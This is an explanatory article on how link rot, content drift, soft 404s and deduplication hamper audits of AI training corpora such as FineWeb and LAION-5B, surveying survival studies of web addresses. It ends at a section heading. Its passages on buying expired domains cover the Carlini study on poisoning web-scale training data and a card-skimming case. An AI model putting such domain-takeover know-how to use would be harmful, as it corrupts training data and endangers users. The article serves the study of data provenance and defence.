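# Web decay and the auditing of AI training data

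## How web pages become training data, and what an audit has to check

Large language models and image generators learn from enormous collections of text and pictures, most of which came from ordinary web pages. Developers, or organisations that supply them, copy the pages, and the developers train models on the copies. The originals stay on the web, where their owners continue to edit, move and delete them. An audit of training data is an attempt to establish which pages a model learned from, in which versions, and on what terms. Auditors often start years after the pages were copied, and by then the live web may no longer match the copies.

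Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied samples of the web since 2007 and gives the results away, does much of the copying. On 15 October 2021, for example, its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, copied a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from the British Allrecipes site. The text ended up in FineWeb, a training corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. The *FineWeb Datasheet* reproduces the finished entry.

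### The server's answer

Before a crawler can fetch a page, it has to look up the site's name in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of which machine each name refers to. If the name has no entry, often because the owner has stopped paying for it, the lookup fails with the code NXDOMAIN and the crawler has no server to contact. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that domain names are leased for short periods, and that once a lease runs out anyone can buy the name and put whatever they like at the old addresses. Because a lookup can also fail for temporary reasons, they counted a domain as expired only after four failures, from two data centres in two different months.

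If the lookup succeeds, the server replies with a three-digit status code. A 200 means success, and the content follows. A 301 means the page has moved permanently, and the server supplies the new address. A 404 means the server is running but has nothing at that address.

These codes are at best a rough guide to what has happened to a page. Link rot occurs when a web address stops returning the page it once did, as when the recipe's address starts returning a 404. Content drift occurs when the address stays the same but the content changes. If the site rewrites the recipe with almonds, the server still answers 200. The site might also delete the recipe and show visitors a page reading "Sorry, this recipe has gone" while still returning a 200. Archivists call this a soft 404, an error or placeholder page that the server wrongly reports as a success, and a program that checks only status codes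 will count it as live. A 301 can hide the same loss if the site redirects all its old recipes to the front page.

### What a capture keeps

Common Crawl saves the server's reply in a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. A capture is one dated copy of one page. Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide reproduces a capture of Wikipedia's article on Saturn from 30 November 2024. The capture contains the time to the second, a unique identifier, the address, the status code (200), the server's technical headers and the full HTML, which is the code a browser uses to build the page.

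It also contains two cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any part of the file changes, even one comma in the Saturn article. Two people with copies of a file can compare their hashes to check whether the copies are identical.

The Saturn capture is good evidence only of what one server sent to one visitor at one moment. Its headers show that the crawler received the page at 14:52, but Wikipedia's server had generated that copy more than three and a half hours earlier and kept it in a cache. A cookie in the reply places the visitor in Ashburn, Virginia. A site that varies its pages by country or by login could have sent another visitor something else.

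Some captures are also incomplete. Common Crawl cut off long pages at 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since, according to its notice *Content is truncated*. The crawler should mark every such cut, but Common Crawl's *No Truncation Indicator in WARC Records* reports that it sometimes did not. The suggested workaround is to treat any capture of exactly 1,048,576 bytes as possibly cut off. There is no workaround for pages cut short by a slow or failed connection.

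The crawler never fetched most of the missing content, though. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announces a two-week crawl of 2.14 billion pages, which is still a sample. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026), so a page's absence from one crawl does not prove that the page was gone. The crawls miss anything a site published and withdrew between two visits.

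Common Crawl files unsuccessful replies separately instead of discarding them, which gives auditors dated evidence of failures as well as successes. It also keeps a separate set of another record especially useful to auditors, copies of robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated crawlers may copy from a website. An index lets auditors find a single capture among petabytes of data. Webrecorder, a maker of web-archiving software, publishes a specification for such indexes that requires each entry to give the address, the status code, a hash of the content and the exact position of the capture in its WARC file.

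### From capture to training text

A web page's HTML contains menus, adverts and layout code as well as its main text, and a program called an extractor has to separate the text from the rest. Common Crawl supplies plain-text versions of its crawls, known as WET files, and several open corpora started from those. For others, the builders ran an extractor of their choice on the HTML. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, list trafilatura for FineWeb, resiliparse for DCLM and jusText for Nemotron-CC. These tools differ in what they keep. jusText generally drops tables, while trafilatura is designed to keep them but can lose the contents of their cells. *AICC* (2025), which introduces a corpus built with a different extraction method, reports that extractors often damage formulas and code too. The choice of extractor also affects which pages end up in the corpus,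 because the quality filters that come next are applied to the extracted text rather than the original page.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes these filters in unusual detail. They block addresses on a list of adult sites, keep only text that a language classifier scores as English, and discard pages with too much repetition or too many signs of poor quality. Some of the rules come from C4, an older corpus whose makers deleted, among other things, lines with terms-of-use or cookie-policy statements. Deleting those lines is sensible if the aim is clean prose, but it makes it harder to find out later on what terms a site offered its content. After the basic filters, the 96 crawls that went into FineWeb still held about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words); the finished corpus has 15 trillion. The corpus contains no list of the rejected pages,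 but anyone with enough computing power can identify them by rerunning the published code on the WARC files.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Changing one comma gives a page a completely different cryptographic hash, so these hashes can't identify near-copies. Penedo and colleagues use MinHash instead. They split each document into overlapping runs of five words, put every run through 112 hash functions and keep the smallest value from each function. The chance that two documents share the smallest value for a given function equals *s*, the proportion of five-word runs they have in common. They divide the 112 values into 14 groups of eight and treat two documents as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group. The probability of such a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77% for documents that share 75% of their runs and 98.8% for documents that share 85%.

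FineWeb's makers keep one document at random from each cluster of duplicates and delete the rest. This is probably the most damaging step in the process for provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when someone copied it and on what terms. If ten other sites had copied the crème brûlée recipe, the surviving entry might carry the address of any of them, and the corpus would then contain the original publisher's text under another site's address. In a newer corpus on its platform, Hugging Face includes the number of duplicates for each entry, the name of the extractor and a flag for cut-off documents, but still not the duplicates' addresses. FineWeb's makers also deduplicate each crawl separately, so a page that Common Crawl visited in several years can appear several times, in different versions.

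Finally, they replace email addresses and public IP addresses in the text, so an entry may no longer match its source exactly.

The recipe's surviving text is a 69-token paragraph describing the pudding, without the ingredients or method that the page presumably had. The record also includes the capture's identifier, the name of the crawl, the address, the date and time, and the path to the WARC file. An auditor can use these to read the page as the crawler received it, whether or not Allrecipes still has it online. The address ends in tracking codes from a "similar recipes" link, so someone who looks up the plain address in another archive could miss this version or find a different one.

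### Three situations an auditor can face

How much the later fate of a page matters depends on what the developer published.

An address-list dataset contains web addresses and their captions or labels, but not the content at those addresses. The best-known, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) took image addresses and descriptions from Common Crawl's metadata, downloaded the pictures, and used an existing model to discard pairs whose picture and description did not match. They released the addresses and descriptions with some measurements and scores, but without the pictures. The fields they list do not include the page where an image appeared or the crawl date, so an auditor with a dead image address has no direct pointer back to a capture.

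DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs, works in much the same way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that everyone who wants the dataset therefore has to scrape the web again. The datasheet to *DataComp* (2023) acknowledges that the images may disappear or change and that the set is too large to archive. The dataset does include a hash of each image, which lets a user detect a substituted picture but not recover the original. Carlini and colleagues note that harmless resizing or re-encoding also changes the hash.

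Decay harms this kind of dataset directly because users download each picture some time after the publisher saw it. Link rot removes some pairs, at rates that researchers have measured by downloading such sets again, and content drift leaves an old caption attached to a new picture. Two laboratories that both trained on "LAION-5B", a year apart, will have trained on somewhat different data. Hong and colleagues report that the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen all disclosed using parts of LAION-5B. Many developers disclose far less, but even these disclosures don't show which files the makers successfully downloaded.

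A snapshot dataset is a frozen copy of the content. Most text corpora built from Common Crawl, including FineWeb, take this form. If Allrecipes closed tomorrow, the 69 tokens would still be in the dataset. The damage to snapshots comes mainly from removals from the web archive. Publishers have sent Common Crawl legal opt-out requests, and it publishes a registry of them. If an archive deletes a capture after such a request, the path in the corpus entry no longer works, and nobody can check the extracted paragraph against the full page. A text corpus also leaves out the pictures, the linked pages and usually the site's terms. An auditor who needs these depends on the live web or another archive, so decay matters again.

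The main obstacle to auditing an undisclosed corpus is secrecy. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons. Penedo and colleagues add that even some models with downloadable parameters, such as Llama 3, were released without their training data, and that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web scrapes. A public archive may therefore never have held the page captures used in training. Even if the web were perfectly preserved, an outsider could not determine from that alone what such a corpus contains.

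Decay still does harm here because it destroys outside evidence. A newspaper that suspects a model of reproducing its article needs the article as it stood before training, with a reliable date. If the newspaper has since rewritten the article and no archive holds the old version, it has little to compare with the model's output. Even if the developer later opened its files, that would not restore the newspaper's own evidence of the original text.

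### The four audit tasks

Rebuilding a training set requires more of the past web than any other audit task. It requires the exact content of every item, the extractor, the filters, their settings and any random choices, such as which duplicate to keep. How much a gap matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to train a broadly similar model can probably do without a few per cent of the pages, but someone trying to explain one strange output cannot, because a missing page may be the cause.

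Tracing can succeed with much less content, but it needs dates and context. For the recipe, the corpus entry gives an address and a time. The auditor still has to find out who wrote the text, whether another site published it first, and what Allrecipes allowed crawlers to copy at the time. The site's current terms and robots.txt are poor evidence of what it allowed in October 2021, so the auditor needs the versions from that month.

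An auditor checks for contamination by finding out whether the training data contained questions or answers from a test on which the model later scored well. With a snapshot dataset, the auditor can search the text. CommonPool's makers tried to remove images that overlapped with their test sets before release, but an outsider can repeat that check only on images that still load. If the corpus is secret, the auditor must use indirect evidence. Dated captures can show whether the test was on a public page before the developer finished collecting data. A membership test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It requires the exact wording of that text and, in many designs, comparable texts that the model cannot have seen. Choosing these comparison texts also requires trustworthy dates.

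Holding a developer to account requires hard-to-dispute evidence of what it took, when, and under what conditions. An independent archive's capture of a site is much stronger evidence than the publisher's memory of it, and a matching hash is stronger still. Disclosure laws can require a developer to describe its sources, but outsiders need records to check that description against. If a company says it obeyed every robots.txt file in 2021, nobody can test that for a particular site unless someone kept the site's file from that year.

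## Studies that revisit old web addresses to see how many still work

The most direct way to measure link rot is to take a list of addresses that worked on a known date, request them all again, and count the failures. Researchers have done this since the 1990s, but their results are hard to reconcile. They usually report a half-life, the time after which half of a set of addresses no longer work, and estimates range from about two years to about 15. An auditor checking a 2015 crawl today would find about 2% of its pages still working if the half-life were two years, and about 60% if it were 15.

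### A million pages from Common Crawl

For the US-based Pew Research Center's study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) drew 999,989 addresses at random from Common Crawl's archives, about 91,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023, using the March/April crawl where there was one. When they requested the addresses again between 12 October and 6 November 2023, a quarter of the pages were gone. Some 16% of the sample had disappeared from sites that still worked, and another 9% were on domains that had stopped working altogether.

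The loss was 38% for pages crawled in 2013, 22% for those crawled in 2021 and 8% for those crawled in 2023, only about half a year before the check. It did not rise steadily with age. Of the pages from 2017, 26% were gone, less than for the newer pages from 2018 (31%) and 2019 (32%). The yearly samples must differ in something besides age, perhaps the mix of sites that Common Crawl was visiting, so age alone doesn't explain the differences between the eleven figures.

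Chapekis and colleagues aimed for the most conservative estimate possible. They counted a page as inaccessible only if its domain had no entry in the Domain Name System or the server returned one of nine status codes, such as 404, 410 ("gone") and 500 ("internal server error"). They counted everything else as accessible, including soft 404s, refusals, and servers that never answered but whose domains still existed. (A note to the report's main chart gives a broader rule, under which any address without a valid status code would count as inaccessible.) After a first request with a one-second time limit, they retried failing pages with the headers of an ordinary browser, then used a longer time limit for pages that had not answered or had replied "too many requests", and finally looked up the missing domains separately.

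The same team followed links on pages from a spring 2023 crawl and found much lower rates of dead links: 6% of links on government pages, 5% of outside links on news sites, and 11% of references on Wikipedia pages. These links were of unknown and often recent date, and site owners can repair them, so the rates are a poor measure of how long a page lasts. The share of Wikipedia pages with at least one dead reference, 54%, depends heavily on how many references each page has.

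### 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and makes them public through its Wayback Machine. Its staff worked with Old Dominion University in Virginia on a much larger study, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024). The team took 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first captured between 1996 and 2021, requested them in June 2023, and in September followed up the ones that redirected. Only 35.3% ended in a success code. The team counted as dead the 25.1% that returned a code in the 400s and the 39.6% that failed in some other way, for example because the domain was gone, the connection timed out or the server reported an internal error.

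Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* that their sample is not random. They started from every 6,000th line of the archive's index. Each line is one capture, so an address with more than 6,000 captures was certain to be included, while an address with a single capture had a 1 in 6,000 chance. They wanted about a million addresses for each year of first capture, and added home pages from the 1990s because those years had too few. They then cut the number of addresses from the biggest domains (Yahoo went from about 457,000 to 489) and, for most years, removed 90% of the domains that had only one address. Favouring often-captured addresses probably raises the survival rate, but the effect of the other steps is unknown.

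For each dead address, Garg and colleagues measured the time from the first successful capture to the first failure after the last successful one. The median was 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for deep links, which lead to a particular page within a site. For all dead addresses, it was 2.3 years, the figure people tend to quote as the lifespan of a web page.

### Links in New York Times articles

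Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021), in *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, started from links that journalists had chosen. The New York Times supplied them with 2,283,445 outside links from 553,693 of its online articles, published between 1996 and mid-2019. They set aside the 28% that led to home pages and ran a script over the deep links, of which 25% were dead. The share was 6% for links from 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998. (They assessed changed pages separately.)

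Zittrain and colleagues' script marked a link as dead if the server returned an error code or could not be reached, or if a deep link redirected to a site's home page. It accepted all other redirects and did not look for soft 404s, so they describe their figures as lower bounds. The figures are not strictly lower bounds, because the error codes included 403, which means the server refused the request, and many servers refuse scripts while still showing the page to human readers.

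The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a newer check of the same kind. The archive's staff could not get the original links, so they collected about 88,000 outside links from archived Times pages published in 2013. They found that 40% no longer worked on the live web, although the archive has copies of nearly all of the missing pages. Pew's figure for pages crawled in 2013 was 38%. The Internet Archive also cites a much higher figure, 66.5% of links dead over nine years, but this is an estimate from Ahrefs, a search-engine-optimisation vendor.

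### Survival analysis and the addresses that are still alive

Some addresses still work when a study ends, so their full lifespans are unknown. An address that first appeared in 2015 and still works in 2023, for example, has a lifespan of at least eight years. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, uses this partial information. Its standard tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, multiplies a running survival estimate by 1 − *d*/*n* at each age at which any address stopped working, where *n* is the number of addresses still under observation at that age and *d* is the number that stopped working. An address that still works counts towards *n* up to its current age and then drops out of the calculation.

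Suppose a researcher has ten addresses. Two stop working after one year, one after two years and one after four. Five still work after ten years. The last also works but is only three years old.

- After one year, eight of the ten addresses survive, so the estimate is 0.8.
- After two years, seven of the remaining eight survive, and the estimate falls to 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7.
- After three years, the young address drops out. It has not died, so the estimate stays at 0.7, but only six addresses are left under observation.
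- After four years, five of those six survive, and the estimate falls to 0.7 × 5/6, or about 0.58.

No other addresses stop working, so the estimated share still working after ten years remains 58%, and the half-life is more than ten years. If the researcher had looked only at the four dead addresses, which lasted one, one, two and four years, the median lifespan would have been a year and a half.

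The Old Dominion figures leave out every address that has lasted, because Garg and colleagues computed lifespans only for 7.4 million addresses that were already dead. They also drew a Kaplan-Meier curve from the same addresses, with a half-life of about two years overall, nine for home pages and one for deep links. The Kaplan-Meier method can account for addresses that still work, but these data contain none, so the curve simply reproduces the lifespans of the dead addresses and has to fall to zero.

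A smaller bias in the other direction makes lifespans look longer. The Wayback Machine may not have visited an address for years before finding it dead, so the measured lifespan is an upper bound on how long the address worked after its first capture. This doesn't make up for leaving out addresses that still work. That omission distorts the figures for recent pages most, because an address first captured in 2019 and dead by June 2023 cannot have lasted much more than four years, however long other addresses from 2019 last.

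This casts doubt on the project's claim that newer addresses have shorter half-lives. Its conference poster, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, six to seven years for the early 2000s, and six months to three years for 2003 to 2021. Newer pages may well be shorter-lived. But if these half-lives were calculated from dead addresses alone, as the poster's overall ones appear to have been, they would be shorter for newer addresses even if the web had not changed.

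### Why the estimates disagree

The disagreement looks largest when Pew's result for 2013 is converted to a half-life. If 62% of pages survive ten years and the rate of loss is constant, about 4.7% of the remaining pages disappear each year (1 − 0.62^(1/10)), and half are gone after 14.5 years. By the same calculation, if 57% of the New York Times deep links from 2008 still worked 11 to 13 years later, their half-life was about 14 to 16 years. Both figures are much higher than the Old Dominion median of 2.3 years.

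Part of the gap disappears if the half-life is estimated from the Old Dominion team's counts of working addresses, which include the survivors, rather than from the lifespans, which don't. More than half of the addresses first captured in 2020 still worked in 2023, but no more than half of those from 2019 did. That suggests a half-life of three or four years for recent pages, still far below 14.5 years. A direct comparison also shows a real difference. About 70% of the pages Common Crawl fetched between 2013 and 2021 still worked in autumn 2023 by Pew's count, while about 40% of the addresses the Wayback Machine first captured between 2012 and 2021 still worked by Old Dominion's.

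The samples probably explain much of this. Pew measured survival from the date Common Crawl fetched a page, when the page might already have been online for ten years. Pages that last only a few weeks often appear and disappear between crawls, so any single crawl contains a disproportionate share of long-lived pages. Old Dominion measured from a page's first capture, which is usually closer to the date it was created, and many pages disappear soon after that date. Common Crawl also favors well-connected sites, which seem likely to last longer than obscure ones. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) explain in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that it ranks candidates by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web.

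The loss of whole domains supports this explanation. In the Old Dominion sample, 22% of addresses were on domains that no longer existed, while 9% of the addresses in Pew's sample were on domains that no longer worked. Differences in how studies interpret status codes have little effect on whether a domain counts as missing, so the two samples must really have differed. Some of the difference is due to age, since the Old Dominion sample goes back to 1996.

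Nearly half of the Old Dominion sample's addresses from 1996 to 2000 still worked, probably because many of them were home pages. But among addresses first captured from 2012 to 2021, home pages and deep links survived at the same rate, about 40%, so a different mix of the two could not have raised that figure to Pew's 70%.

The counting rules differ as well:

| What happens when the researchers request the page | Chapekis and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Zittrain and colleagues |
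|---|---|---|---|
| The server refuses the request (403) | Working | Dead | Dead |
| The domain exists but the server never answers | Working | Dead | Dead |
| The server reports an internal error (500) | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| A deep link redirects to a home page that loads | Working | Working | Dead |
| The server sends a soft 404 | Working | Working | Working |

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the first two rows can matter. In October 2026, Zhang requested 4,795 pages cited as sources in ExpertQA, a 2023 dataset of AI-written answers to experts' questions. Of these, 11.8% were dead in the strict sense of a 404, a 410 or a missing domain, and another 25.7% returned a code that signals a refusal. Counting refusals as dead raises the total to 37.5%. Counting everything except a 200 as dead, which is close to the Old Dominion rule, raises it to about 48%, though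 that includes pages that Zhang's program skipped because robots.txt forbade the visit.

Many of the refused pages still exist. Across all the pages in Zhang's study, a full browser received a 200 from 43.5% of those that had blocked the simple program. Sites may have blocked fewer automated visitors in 2023, so the effect on the Old Dominion count could have been smaller. Garg and colleagues report their failures in groups too broad to recount under Pew's rules. Pew's list has the same problem to a small degree, because it treats 503 ("service unavailable") as a sign that a page is gone, while at least one study of bot-blocking that Zhang cites treats it as a refusal.

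Redirects complicate all of these studies. In June 2023, 15% of the Old Dominion addresses returned a page directly and 40% redirected. Many of these redirects were trivial, such as a switch from http to https, but 3.5 million led to a genuinely different address. Counting all of those as dead could have lowered the survival rate from 35.3% to as low as 22%. Some clearly did not lead to the original content. One expired job advertisement at the Colorado School of Mines redirected to the school's home page, and 489 addresses ended at a YouTube video that pranksters use for "rickrolling".

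Newer studies of narrower groups of pages confirm that redirects are unreliable. *Beyond "[at]"* (2026) examines the home pages that computer scientists had registered in a directory. Of those that could still be reached, 26% redirected, and 36.1% of the redirects led to a page other than the scholar's, most often the front page of an institution. A status check would have counted nearly all of them as working. Redirects can also make a live page look dead. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) covers some 6,700 links to software from publicly funded research, about three-quarters of which worked. For 309 of the links, the script stopped after 30 redirects, and the paper suggests that the redirects may be a defence against automated scraping.

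None of the three main studies removed soft 404s from its count of working pages, so all three overstate survival. Because Pew and Old Dominion both left them in, soft 404s can explain the gap between the two studies only if they were much more common in Pew's sample. When Zhang also counted as dead the error pages, substitute pages and placeholder pages on unused domains that had returned a 200, the share of dead sources rose from 11.8% to 16.0%. Zhang also requested random addresses that had never existed from about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200.

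### The best estimate for pages in a training crawl

Pew's figures are the closest match for pages that entered a training set through Common Crawl. They come from the same archive as many corpora and measure the time since the crawl, which is the interval an auditor cares about. Most pages created in 2013 may have disappeared before any crawler found them, but this doesn't matter to the auditor because those pages never reached a training set. The Old Dominion figures are more useful for learning what happens to addresses from the time they are first archived, including the many that don't last long.

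*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) gives a third short half-life, about 2.2 years, inferred from the overlap between successive crawls of German university sites. Like the first two, it is poorly suited to estimating how many old addresses still work, because it measures how long a crawler keeps finding an address, and a crawler can stop finding one that still works.

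Based on Pew's numbers, an auditor should expect to lose roughly 8% of pages within half a year of a crawl, about a fifth after two and a half years, and nearly two-fifths after ten. If the 2013 pages have kept disappearing at the same average rate since Pew checked them, a little over half still work at the end of 2026. The half-life of 14.5 years is only a rough summary of this pattern. A constant loss of 4.7% a year would remove a little over 2% of pages in the first six months, far less than the 8% Pew found, so the losses must slow down later. Common Crawl's own records support this. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano could fit them only by dividing the domains into a stable core, about 40% of the total, and a remainder that turns over quickly.

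These estimates cover only missing pages, so they understate the loss of usable evidence. Pew counts a page as working even if it is a soft 404, it blocks automated visitors or its content has changed. But Pew sampled from everything Common Crawl fetched, including the spam and near-empty pages that corpus builders filter out. If those pages disappear sooner than the rest, the pages in a training corpus will have survived somewhat better than Pew's figures suggest.

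## Studies that compare old and new versions of the same page

A working address helps an auditor only if the page still has the content that the crawler copied. To check this, a researcher needs an old copy, the live page and a way to measure how much they differ. Cryptographic hashes are too sensitive for this, because even a new advert changes the hash. *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork) describes an early project that crawled 720,000 pages every day for four months and counted a page as changed whenever its hash changed. *Evaluating document similarity detection approaches* (Eve, 2024) cites an older finding that 16.5% of websites changed on every visit, even when one visit immediately followed another. Most later studies compare text rather than hashes.

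### How to measure drift

The researcher first chooses a reference capture, an archived copy of the page as it stood on the date of interest. Archives seldom hold one from the exact day. In *Scholarly Context Not Found*, Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) studied web pages cited in scholarly articles and accepted any capture made within 14 days of an article's publication. They concede in their summary for the LSE blog (2015) that the window is somewhat arbitrary.

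In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) used a stricter test. They kept a page only if its last capture before the citing article was published and its first capture afterward had the same text. If the two matched, the article's author had almost certainly seen that text.

The researcher then fetches the live page and extracts the text of both versions, ideally without menus, adverts, readers' comments or the banners that web archives insert. Changes in any of these that remain can be mistaken for drift in the page's content. Jones and colleagues tested their extraction on 120,734 pairs of captures that the original servers had marked as the same version, and the extracted text was identical in 98.9% of the pairs. But the cleaning they describe removes only code and archive banners, not menus or adverts.

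The last step is to score how similar the texts are. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both versions, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a recipe page reads "The topping contains no peanuts and keeps for two days", which has ten different words. If the owner changes "no" to "some", the versions share nine words out of eleven. If the owner instead leaves the text alone and a reader adds the comment "Lovely pudding, my guests agreed", they share ten out of fifteen.

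| Change to the page | Jaccard similarity | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" becomes "some" | 9/11 = 0.82 | Same | Same | Drifted |
| A reader adds a comment | 10/15 = 0.67 | Same | Drifted | Drifted |

No threshold flags the dangerous edit without also flagging the harmless comment. Eve suggests a related measure, containment, which divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the old version. The page with the added comment then scores 1, and the page with the peanut edit scores 0.9. But a page that keeps its old text and adds a retraction at the top also scores 1, so containment would miss the retraction.

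The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. When Eve replaced one paragraph of a four-paragraph document, Jaccard similarity fell to 0.70, while a method that compares average word meanings still gave 0.98. That method gave 0.91 to two unrelated long documents. Eve prefers the older, word-based measures because a scholar may have quoted the exact wording. Auditors often need the exact wording too, since a paraphrase can't replace the text that a model learned from.

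### Web references in scholarly articles

Klein and colleagues extracted more than a million references to ordinary web pages from 3.5 million science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012. About three-quarters of the references had no capture within the 14-day window. The team concluded that reference rot, its term for link rot and content drift together, affected one in five of all the articles and seven in ten of those that cited web pages. These figures reflect dead links and missing captures rather than observed changes, because the team did not compare any texts.

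Jones and colleagues made the comparison with the same references in August 2015. They searched 19 web archives and found comparable captures from before and after publication for 648,253 of the references. The two captures matched on all four of the team's similarity measures in 313,591 cases. Of these pages, 241,091 still returned usable text on the live web, and 76% of those had drifted.

That percentage is easy to misread because "drifted" here means anything short of a perfect score. A corrected typo or a new menu item could be enough. The team also accepted whatever text the live server returned, which could include an error page or a notice refusing automated visitors.

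However, the method selects unusually stable pages, because it excludes those whose captures before and after the citing article's publication differ. *Reference rot is worse than you think* (2016) points out that Jones and colleagues set aside 52% of references for this reason. One was the home page of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, whose content and design changed dramatically between May and August 2009, while an article citing it was coming out. The pages that remained included an astronomer's table at the University of Hawaii that had not changed in 19 years.

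Jones and colleagues also report a more lenient count, which accepts an average score above 80 out of 100. About 60% to 70% of the references from 2012 passed, depending on the collection of articles, although only about 25% were unchanged. Of the references from 2009, 40% to 60% passed.

The lenient count probably overstates stability, because two of the four measures, Jaccard and the similar Sørensen-Dice, compare sets of characters instead of words. In the paper's own example, "birds eat cats" and "birds eat cake" share ten of eleven characters, counting the space, and score 91. With sets of words, they would share two of four and score 50. Any long English page uses nearly the whole alphabet, so even unrelated pages should score close to 100 on both measures. A page would then pass if the other two measures averaged only a little over 60.

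*Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2025) cites a 2017 study of references in doctoral theses that put drift at about 50%. Much of the difference between such figures probably comes from how each study defines drift.

### Judging whether a page still serves its purpose

Human reviewers can distinguish trivial changes to a page, such as a new menu, from small ones that alter its meaning, such as a missing "no". For the New York Times study, Zittrain and colleagues had people check 4,500 randomly chosen deep links that still worked. The reviewers marked a link as drifted if it no longer led to the information the Times article had referred to. The team's article in the Columbia Journalism Review, *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, reports that 13% had drifted, with 4% of links from 2019 and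 25% of links from 2009 affected. Counting the quarter of all deep links that were already dead, about 35% no longer led to what the journalist had wanted readers to see.

The rate varies with the kind of page. Reyes Ayala, Du and Han, in *Detecting Content Drift on the Web Using Web Archives and Textual Similarity*, compared captures from three Canadian web archive collections with the live pages by eye. They judged that 33% of the captures about a 2016 wildfire had drifted, but only 10% of those about an Indigenous protest movement, although both collections consisted mostly of news and social media. (The paper gives 25% for all three collections together, but its counts add up to about 19%.)

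They also tried to automate the judgement by comparing only the pages' titles. They first tried similarity thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, but these flagged sites that had only lengthened or shortened a title, so they settled on 0.6. The program agreed with the reviewers 85% of the time, but a program that never reported drift would have agreed about 81% of the time. By the paper's counts, the title test missed 93 of the 290 captures that the reviewers considered drifted.

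Zhang also used the ExpertQA sources for the newest large measurement of drift, which covers 6,156 pairs of a claim and a cited page. In each pair, a passage recorded in 2023 had supported the claim at least in part. A language model judged whether the live page still did. Nearly half the pairs could not be judged because the page was dead, blocked the request or otherwise failed to load.

When Zhang treated every response with an HTTP 200 (success) status as the cited page, 274 of 1,254 pairs, or 21.9%, appeared to have drifted. But 217 of the 274 responses were not usable copies of the page. Of these, 73 were refusals or bot checks, 48 were pages missing some or all of their main content, and 96 were error pages, substitute pages or parked domains (unused domains showing a placeholder or adverts). Removing all unusable responses lowered the drift rate to 5.8%.

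For an auditor, 5.8% is too low. Zhang was right to remove the refusals, because the original page may still exist behind them, but a parked domain or a substitute page means the address has lost its content. Adding back the 96 parked domains and substitute pages gives 153 out of 1,254, or about 12% after three years. Some of the blocked pages may also have changed.

### What takes the old page's place

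Often the replacement is a legitimate update. Zittrain and colleagues found a 2008 article that linked to a New York City Council member's page. The address now leads to the page of whoever represents the district, because it belongs to the office rather than the member.

Redirects complicate counts of dead links and are another source of drift. In the protest collection, Reyes Ayala and colleagues found an archived National Post article whose address now leads to the newspaper's home page.

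A page's content changes most completely when the owner lets the domain lapse and someone else buys it. Klein, Shipman and Nelson (2010), in *Is This a Good Title?*, found unrelated content at the address of the Hypertext 2006 conference and suspected that the organisers had failed to renew the domain. The conference's pages had moved to a new address.

The website of Hiberlink, the project behind the study by Klein and colleagues, has also been replaced. Its researchers had helped establish the term "reference rot" and urged scholars to cite archived copies of web pages. According to a University of Edinburgh blog post, hiberlink.org appears to have expired and passed to an unknown party selling "virtual data rooms", a kind of online document storage. A capture from March 2022 shows the project's site, but one from March 2025 shows a guide to the storage product. The university's record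 for the Hiberlink dataset linked to the domain, and Jones and colleagues cite it in their paper on content drift. A reader who follows that reference today could conclude that Hiberlink was a software business.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes how criminals bought the expired domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from the domain, and the criminals used it to steal card details from the shops' customers.

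Web archives keep capturing an address after hackers deface the site or it changes owners. *The Off-Topic Memento Toolkit* (2018) describes software for finding captures that no longer fit their collection, including these. An auditor who opens the latest capture may therefore see the hacker's or new owner's page instead of the original.

### Why drift can mislead an auditor more than a dead link

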